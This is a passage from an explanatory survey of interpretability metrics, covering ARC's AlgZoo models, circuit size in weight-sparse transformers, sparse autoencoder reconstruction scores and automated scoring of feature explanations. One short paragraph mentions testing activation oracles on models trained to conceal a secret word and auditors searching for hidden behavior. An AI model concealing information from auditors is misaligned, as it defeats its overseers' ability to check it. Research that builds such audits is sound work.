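*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), supports the opposite yardstick, the smallest model that researchers still cannot fully explain. ARC released it after the debate between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC failed to fully understand it.

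ARC's standard is far stricter than the standards used for the table. An explanation must let someone estimate the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. ARC counts, in bits, how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. Each yes-or-no fact looked up in the weights, such as whether a weight is positive, adds one bit to the total, and any remaining surprise about the accuracy adds to it too. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

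One example is a model with 10 parameters that receives two numbers and has to point to the smaller one. It errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions in which the output is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing the two coefficients in four of the regions took another 4. In the remaining two regions, the coefficients had to be equal to within about one part in 2,048, and checking this took around 22 bits. The estimated error rate was very close to the measured one, so almost no surprise remained. ARC considers the total of about 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization that training had to do.

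Checking every region this way quickly becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for the 32-parameter model. The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, takes in ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. For example, one roughly tracks the largest number so far, and another the largest when one particular number is left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC used the same idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate, but couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to it.

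That would count as a success in many circuit studies because it identifies parts and suggests an algorithm, much as Lieberum and colleagues did for a model about 160 million times as large. It fails ARC's standard because it doesn't estimate the smaller model's accuracy well enough. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough even to match the precision of testing the model on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

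This yardstick improves on the size record by including failures. But the jump from 32 to 432 partly reflects which models ARC chose to study, and the true limit of its methods may lie anywhere between. Even here, parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because each extra number in the sequence adds another step of computation with the same weights.

### Circuit size at a given level of capability

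Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead measured how large a circuit has to be to perform a task, in models of equal overall ability. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand weights were nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

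The researchers tested each model on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error on the task below a fixed limit. The model's score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of connections left. When sparse and ordinary models had the same overall prediction error on Python code, the circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models.

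The circuit for closing strings has nine connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Circuits like this one are sufficient for their tasks. They are also necessary, since removing only them severely reduces performance.

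Another circuit closes nested lists. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, which led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error. Long lists did cause this error, and they also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy. They interpreted circuits by hand for just three tasks, picked because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

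*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike those in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to explain a frontier model fully in this way. But they have trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

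Circuit size at equal capability has a clear advantage as a yardstick, because researchers can't improve it just by choosing a bigger model. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank, contrary to the usual assumption that larger models are harder to interpret.

### Models built to be interpretable

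Some developers build explanations into the model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. They assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, trained a system to label text with them, and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens of training data. The model has a layer of concepts between the main transformer and the output. Each word's score is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts and a remainder, so users can see which concepts raised a word's score and can strengthen or suppress those concepts.

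According to the developers, making Steerling-8B interpretable reduces its performance only slightly. They report that it scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and that their interpretability metrics improve with scale. These are a company's claims about its own model on its own metrics, but if they are correct, they weaken the common belief that interpretable models must perform worse.

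Even so, Steerling-8B shouldn't count as an 8-billion-parameter entry after Alpaca. The series tracks how well researchers can explain models that nobody designed to be explained, and here the developers created the concept layer and chose the model's size. A company with more money could raise the record by training a larger version, without anybody learning more about existing models. The built-in explanation also covers only the last stage, where concepts contribute to a word. It doesn't show how a transformer with billions of weights produces those concepts, which is the kind of question Wang and colleagues asked about GPT-2 small. The weight-sparse models don't belong in the series either, because their training also makes them easier to interpret.

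### Is parameter count a sound axis?

Parameter count is a poor measure of understanding because it doesn't show how much of a model researchers have explained. Matching an answer to its letter is a small part of what a 70-billion-parameter model does, yet explaining part of that step is enough to plot the result at 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues chose the task partly because it was algorithmic, like the tasks in earlier successful work on circuits. They reported that the standard techniques carried over readily, but working out what the components were computing was much harder.

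The parameter count is itself ambiguous. A weight-sparse model might have a thousand weights for every nonzero one, and the chart could use either the full count or the nonzero count. Claude models have no public parameter count, so the series ends just as researchers begin to study systems that many people use.

The record still has a limited use, which is to show that a technique can run on a large model and find something there. This was in real doubt in 2022, when Wang and colleagues named scaling to larger models as a future challenge. By the following summer, researchers had applied patching to a model hundreds of times the size of theirs.

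A sounder series would keep the behavior, the test and the required score fixed and change only the model. Wang and colleagues took a first step by studying the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name, so the explanation of the smaller model did not carry over unchanged.

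## Reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to describe whatever a layer of the model represents, so researchers can't score it on a single task as they can a circuit, which explains one behavior. Instead, they run the SAE on ordinary text and measure how closely it rebuilds the model's activations from a few active latents. Karvonen and colleagues say that by 2025 most work on improving SAEs relied mainly on such reconstruction scores.

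### Four quantities

The simplest score is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an activation *x* and its rebuilt copy *x̂*:

MSE = E‖x − x̂‖²

where E stands for the average over many tokens of text. Its size depends on how large the activations are, so an error of 5 could be excellent in one layer and terrible in another. *Explained variance* corrects for this by comparing the SAE with a trivial rival that always outputs the average activation *x̄*:

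explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE no better than the trivial rival scores 0.

Sparsity needs its own number, L0, the average count of active latents:

L0 = E‖h‖₀

Training can't minimize L0 directly, because a count changes in whole-number steps and provides no gradient to follow. So standard SAEs penalize the sum of the latent values instead.

Squared error treats every direction in the activation alike, but a model may depend heavily on a small part of it. Researchers therefore also insert the rebuilt activation into the running model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They use the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the right token a higher probability. *Loss recovered* puts the damage on a scale:

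loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Here L_original is the intact model's loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and L_zero is the loss with the activation set to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) took both the L0 and loss recovered metrics from 2023 work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic.

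### The sparsity-fidelity curve

An SAE can usually improve its reconstruction by using more latents, so neither L0 nor a reconstruction score means much alone. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis in their charts as an extreme case. It describes each activation along as many directions as the activation has dimensions, so it reconstructs every activation perfectly, but nearly all of its directions are active at once.

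To compare two designs fairly, researchers train several SAEs of each design at different levels of sparsity and plot reconstruction against L0, which gives a sparsity-fidelity curve for each design. If a new design's curve is better at every L0, the design is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it improves reconstruction without reducing sparsity.

Gated SAEs achieve such a gain by reducing a bias caused by the usual penalty on latent values. This penalty pushes all the values towards zero, including those the SAE needs. Suppose a single latent with value *h* has to reconstruct an activation of size 1, and the penalty's weight, λ, is also 1. Training then minimizes (1 − *h*)² + *h*. A perfect copy, *h* = 1, gives a loss of 1, but *h* = ½ gives a loss of only 0.75, so the SAE learns to output half of what it should. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated choosing which latents are active from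 estimating how large they are, and applied the penalty only to the choice. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, their SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction. The comparison was fair because they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make up for the extra computation that gating requires.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed the sparsity penalty. Its TopK design keeps the *k* largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 in advance. TopK reconstructed activations better than the standard design at the same L0, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

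Researchers understandably settled on this curve, which needs no answer key and measures roughly what SAE training already tries to optimize. It also gave clear winners where other tests did not. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate latents without knowing which design they came from, the ratings didn't establish whether gated or ordinary SAEs were easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, where papers on new designs present the curve as the main result and their interpretability results are often secondary or inconclusive.

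A design that clearly leads may do so on only part of the curve. Karvonen and colleagues tested the designs on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and found clear differences below an L0 of 100, but most of these were much smaller between 100 and 500. Scores are also hard to compare across dictionaries of different sizes. More latents give the SAE more ways to encode an activation, so Gao and colleagues call it unfair to compare squared error between a small dictionary and a large one. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach a given error at a fixed L0, so the same score on two models does not reflect the same achievement.

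### The trouble with 98%

Loss recovered depends heavily on the ablation used as the floor, so it isn't a percentage of the model's performance, although it looks like one. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction and to 12.0 with the activation set to zero. The SAE adds 0.2 out of a possible 10, so it recovers 98%. With a milder ablation, such as replacing the activation with its average, the loss might rise only to 4.0. The SAE then adds 0.2 out of a possible 2, so it recovers 90%. The apparent shortfall is five times as large, even though the SAE is the same and the model predicts text equally well with it.

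Gao and colleagues object to the zero floor because an SAE that captures the model's behavior very poorly can still look good by comparison. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, and setting that to zero erases what all the earlier parts of the model have computed.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" (Gao et al., 2024) proposes expressing the damage from inserting an SAE as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Loss falls fairly predictably as developers train a family of models with more compute, so researchers can estimate how much compute would produce a model as good as the one with the SAE inserted. The paper's largest SAE had 16 million latents and was applied to one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

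The two figures are compatible because a small reduction in loss requires a large increase in compute. For illustration, assume that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. In the example above, the SAE increases the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, a factor of 1.1. The equivalent model would use 1.1 to the power −20, or about 15%, of the original compute.

This measure needs no ablation. It also partly answers a question raised by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which couldn't tell how small the reconstruction error needed to be, since a tenfold drop in compute is plainly large. But using it requires knowing how loss changes with compute in the relevant family of models. OpenAI had a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, while an outside researcher with a single open model would have to estimate the relationship from other sources. The measure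 also doesn't show which of the model's abilities the SAE damaged.

### Better reconstruction and better features

Gao and colleagues found some evidence that SAEs with better reconstruction also tend to have better features. They assembled 61 datasets for concepts that a good SAE ought to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and checked how well the best single latent predicted each one. Larger dictionaries, which also reconstruct activations more accurately, generally did better on this test and on others. Increasing L0 improved reconstruction and, up to a point, the prediction of known concepts, but it made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens.

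Karvonen and colleagues' example of an unlimited dictionary with one active latent shows that such a link isn't guaranteed in principle. Gao and colleagues make the same argument, and add that an infinitely wide TopK SAE with their starting weights would be optimal before any training. Nobody can build an infinite dictionary, but a very large one can get somewhat closer to that case, and its score would improve as it did.

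Another test is to train SAEs on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, using transformers with random weights, and got scores broadly similar to those for trained transformers. A 2026 version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings" across a range of model sizes and ways of randomizing the weights. A random network's activations still carry information about which words are in the text, so they have some structure for an SAE to find. A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though SAEs may still find such things in trained models.

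### Sanity checks with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the link directly, using artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to make each activation. They gave four SAE designs favorable settings that matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A feature's recovery score was its cosine similarity to the nearest latent, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

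When every feature was equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict limit on active latents for each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch of activations.

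Features in real models differ greatly in how often they occur, so the researchers also varied the frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute so little to the average squared error that missing them barely lowers an SAE's explained variance.

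The explained variance of 0.67 in these experiments isn't very high by the standards of SAEs on real models. The artificial features also occur independently of one another, unlike those in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations between features to make recovery harder. But on SynthSAEBench, an artificial test with correlated features, their four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance as on feature recovery at 20 active latents. Reconstruction scores may therefore help to rank designs in some settings, even when they can't show how many features each design has found.

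### Random baselines on real models

Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three deliberately weakened versions. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each latent adds to the copy. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at random values, and another froze the encoder's. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, which started from random directions that training could adjust as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. If the standard metrics detect real features, a normal SAE should easily beat all three.

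These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single latent predicts a labeled concept, and editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without affecting others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
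| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. This is sound for probing and editing but needs qualifying for reconstruction, which separated trained SAEs from the baselines better than the other two metrics did. Their main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each metric. The fully trained SAE beat that baseline on explained variance by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons across two models, compared with 21 for probing and 20 for editing. SAEs with fully random directions did much worse on reconstruction.

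Only the soft-frozen decoder came close, and it is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. A latent that turned the full 37 degrees towards a feature would reach a similarity of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting close enough to a given feature to line up with it completely, but the decoder can still learn a good deal without an exact match. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.69 while the editing score fell only to 0.68.

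Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs and are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each metric separately. The baselines would be a more informative floor for reconstruction scores than a zeroed activation.

### Similar scores, different features

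Reconstruction also improves much faster than the features settle. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' training runs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.86 by the end. At the 5% point, most of the decoder's directions were still close to their random starting points.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied this gap by varying the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, and generally very close from 25 million onwards. The features differed from the reference's far more, although the zero floor makes differences in loss recovered look small.

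To compare features, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the reference SAE so that the total similarity across all pairs was as high as possible. They did this twice, once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. If both pairings picked the same partner, they counted the latent as having a counterpart. They counted it as shared only if its encoder and decoder similarities to that partner were also above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B they found:

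| Training tokens | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

A latent and its counterpart may respond to unrelated things. In one moderately similar pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a highly similar pair, both latents responded to comparatives such as "more than". The stricter count is therefore the better guide. By that count, more than two-thirds of the BatchTopK features at 50 million tokens had no match in an SAE with nearly the same reconstruction score.

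When Ghosh and colleagues chose training activations for variety instead of at random, reconstruction got worse, but automated explanation scores improved in 79% of comparisons.

The study by Ghosh and colleagues can't show how much of the mismatch comes from having less data, because it doesn't compare two SAEs that were each trained on 500 million tokens from different random starts. The overlap it reports may also be higher than it would be with different random starts. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose varied the starting weights and found that SAEs trained on identical data learned substantially different features.

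More data would remove the differences only under certain conditions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features if, among other things, every best solution to the training problem contains the same features. Korznikov and colleagues note that this condition often fails in dictionary learning, the older mathematical problem that SAEs are meant to solve, where several different dictionaries can fit the same data.

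Unstable features are not necessarily noise. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that features which change with the random start contribute little to reconstruction and lie within small groups of dimensions that do recur. Two SAEs may be dividing up the same space along different axes, and either set of axes can be used to reconstruct the activation. But anyone who wants to name a single latent and treat it as part of the model's own vocabulary needs to check that another training run would find it. Ghosh and colleagues recommend reporting that check separately from the reconstruction score.

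## Automated scoring of neuron and feature explanations

Even a perfect reconstruction score doesn't show what each latent represents, and a large SAE has millions of latents to describe and check. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for this work. One model, the explainer, reads examples and writes a description of the latent. A second, the judge, sees only the description and predicts where the latent will be active. The explanation score measures how well those predictions match the real activations.

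### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this procedure at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and judge, and applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a small version for SAE features:

1. Take 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, record the feature's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
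2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the numbers, and ask when the feature is active.
3. Give GPT-4's explanation to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the activation on each token of five other highly activating fragments and five random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

If *a* is the real activation on a token, *p* the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* their averages, the score is

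r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where the sums run over all tokens in all the fragments. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and useless predictions score about 0. Scale doesn't matter, so a judge whose predictions are all twice too high loses nothing.

OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.160.

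A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that the explainer failed to find one, or that the judge misapplied it. OpenAI found signs of the first two. Training models with different activation functions improved the scores, which suggests that some neurons are easier to describe. But a neuron's score can also rise without any change in the neuron, since people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, more capable explainers got higher average scores, and GPT-4 improved its scores when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations.

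### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a number for every token. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the judge reads the description and a passage, and answers whether any token in the passage would activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the judge answers whether they fit the description.

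Researchers summarize the answers in several ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of active examples to which the judge answers yes and the share of inactive ones to which it answers no. Others use the AUROC, the probability that the judge rates a random active example above a random inactive one. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. SAEBench uses a form of detection. Karvonen and colleagues test each description on passages that activate the latent at different strengths, mixed with random passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the resulting score as

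score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷ = y]

which is the share of the M passages for which the judge's answer *ŷ* matches the truth *y*.

All these scores depend on which inactive examples the test contains. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall, because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but low precision, because it also covers many cases in which it is inactive. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is precise but misses the cases after "won't", so its recall is low.

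Simulation scoring favors the broad explanation. Suppose ten fragments totaling 640 tokens contain five equally strong activations of this feature and no other occurrences of "stop". The broad explanation predicts the activation on every token correctly and scores 1. If one fragment also mentions a bus stop, the score drops only to 0.91. Few random fragments contain the word, so the test seldom reveals that the explanation is too broad.

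### A high score for a description that is usually wrong

Balanced tests have a related problem. A judge can score well on them even if most of its flags would be wrong in ordinary text, where a latent is almost always inactive. Suppose a latent is active on 1 token in 1,000, and a judge using its description correctly classifies 90% of the active tokens and 90% of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the judge would flag 900 of the 1,000 active tokens, but also 99,900 of the 999,000 inactive ones. Only 0.9% of its 100,800 flags would be correct. For even half of its flags to be correct, the judge would need to reject 99.91% of the inactive tokens.

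The distortion is smaller when the judge classifies whole passages. If the active tokens are scattered at random, about 3% of 32-token passages contain at least one. With the same 90% accuracy, about 23% of the passages the judge flags would contain an active token, which is still far below what a reader would expect from a score of 0.9.

One remedy is to test explanations on harder inactive examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a test on up to 50 passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. For the "stop" feature, such a passage might well contain "stop" in another context. The paper also gives the explainer examples from every quartile of activation strength in addition to the strongest ones, because a description based only on the strongest can be too narrow.

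In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the precision and recall of GPT-4's explanations from the OpenAI study. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

### Scores based on interventions

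An explanation can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without showing what the neuron does in the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could help the model count sentences. The explanation and its score would be the same in either case.

Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which checks whether changing a neuron changes how the model handles the concept that the neuron is said to represent. For the neurons GPT-4 had explained, they found little or no such effect. This is a problem for anyone who wants to control a model through its neurons, but it doesn't prove that the explanations were wrong. If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them may do little even when its explanation is accurate.

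Bills and colleagues also experimented with ablation scoring, which is based on interventions. Leo Gao, a member of that team, now favors the stricter test of running the model on activations simulated from the explanations. This test checks the explanations on everything the model does with the activations. It also requires a prediction for every unit, so a few excellent explanations can't make up for thousands of poor ones.

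### Similar scores for random networks

The best-known challenge to explanation scores is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap and colleagues. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In two of the three random versions, they drew the weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They also ran a control that replaced each token's usual vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared. Llama-3.1-70B explained 100 latents from each SAE and then scored its own explanations by fuzzing.

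In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The two results are compatible because the random versions also scored relatively low in the smallest Pythia models and caught up only as the models got larger.

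The likely reason is that many latents respond to a single word. One latent in a random network was active on "small", and others on "tasks" or "papers". A judge can easily predict when such a latent will be active, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens using entropy, which is zero if the latent responds to only one token. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and matched their descriptions well.

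Defenders of SAEs reply that the average score hides this difference, and that SAEs on trained models find more. Heap and colleagues agree, but add that an SAE on a random network may be accurately capturing what little that network does, which is to pass on information about the words in its input.

This is a good defense of SAEs, but it makes the average score a weaker yardstick. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. If researchers had applied the same test to a larger model each year, the average would have gone up even if all the models had random weights. The score can also stay about the same when reconstruction is poor. When Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs with only four active latents at a time, explained variance was clearly worse but the explanation scores were similar.

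### Getting the answers without the explanation

Chen found that a judge could pass some of these tests without reading the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing results for many latents in GPT-2 small. Its active examples are 17-token passages, usually with the strongest activation on the ninth token. Chen tried a rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 random latents, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same examples.

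Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. The rule's exact score depends on that reconstruction. With marks at random positions on the inactive examples, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

Another cue in OpenAI's data is the order of the passages, because the file for each neuron lists its five most activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160, even though this rule ignores which words in a passage matter. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut.

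Examples also leak from the explanation step into the scoring step. For every latent that Chen checked in delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples.

None of this shows that judges use the shortcut. Chen tested three judges on the 11 active examples with no mark on the ninth token, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and each judge correctly accepted 9 or 10. Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options, to score 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages and on web passages cut at random points. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the web passages, though the web passages were also longer and had a different mix of active and inactive examples. The latents ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Scores may therefore be inflated even when they put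 latents in roughly the right order.

Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score that any rule can get without the explanation, and checking the score when the judge receives another latent's explanation. With the wrong explanations, Jev's score on the random-cut passages fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both judges were clearly using the explanations. This check takes few resources, and a raw score is hard to interpret without it.

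### The luck of the draw

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much a feature's score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. It kept Gemini Flash as the judge throughout and changed one other part of the procedure at a time. For each change, it computed the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

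which is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise. These are the results for SAE features in Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

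Rewording an explanation barely changed its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope, but it did change its fuzzing score. Drawing a new random sample of examples from the same texts completely reordered the features by simulation score. For both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as often as expected by chance. A researcher who picks the top features for a steering experiment may therefore be choosing features that scored well by chance.

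Low agreement between scores from different text sources is less worrying, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, where this explanation is weak because both are general collections of text.

Averages over many features are steadier, because random errors cancel out. The average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) likewise found that SAEBench's average score for one SAE was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs. But the differences between SAE designs are also small. For simulation scores in Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%.

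### Descriptions of a single activation

Some newer methods describe a single activation in words. An *activation oracle*, for example, is a model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as what that model is about to write. Because each answer concerns one moment in one text, a judge can't test it by predicting activity across many texts. Researchers can instead ask questions with known answers, such as what secret word they trained the model to conceal, and score the method by the share of correct answers.

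The lesson of the random networks also applies to oracles. An oracle that correctly names the topic of a passage may have recovered a few words from the activation and guessed the rest, as any capable language model could. A convincing test compares the oracle with a language model that sees only the text, and with the same oracle given an activation from an unrelated passage. Questions about facts that appear nowhere in the text are a better test still, and auditors who use oracles to look for hidden behavior ask such questions.

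### Can scores from different years form a series?

Nearly every part of the procedure has changed since 2023.

| Study | What it explains | Explainer | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Correlation |
| Karvonen and colleagues, 2025 | Latents in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M | A language model | The same model | Accuracy |
| Heap and colleagues, 2025–26 | Latents in Pythia models | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | AUROC, mainly for fuzzing |
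| *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, July 2026 | Latents in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B | Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini | Gemini Flash | Four different scores |
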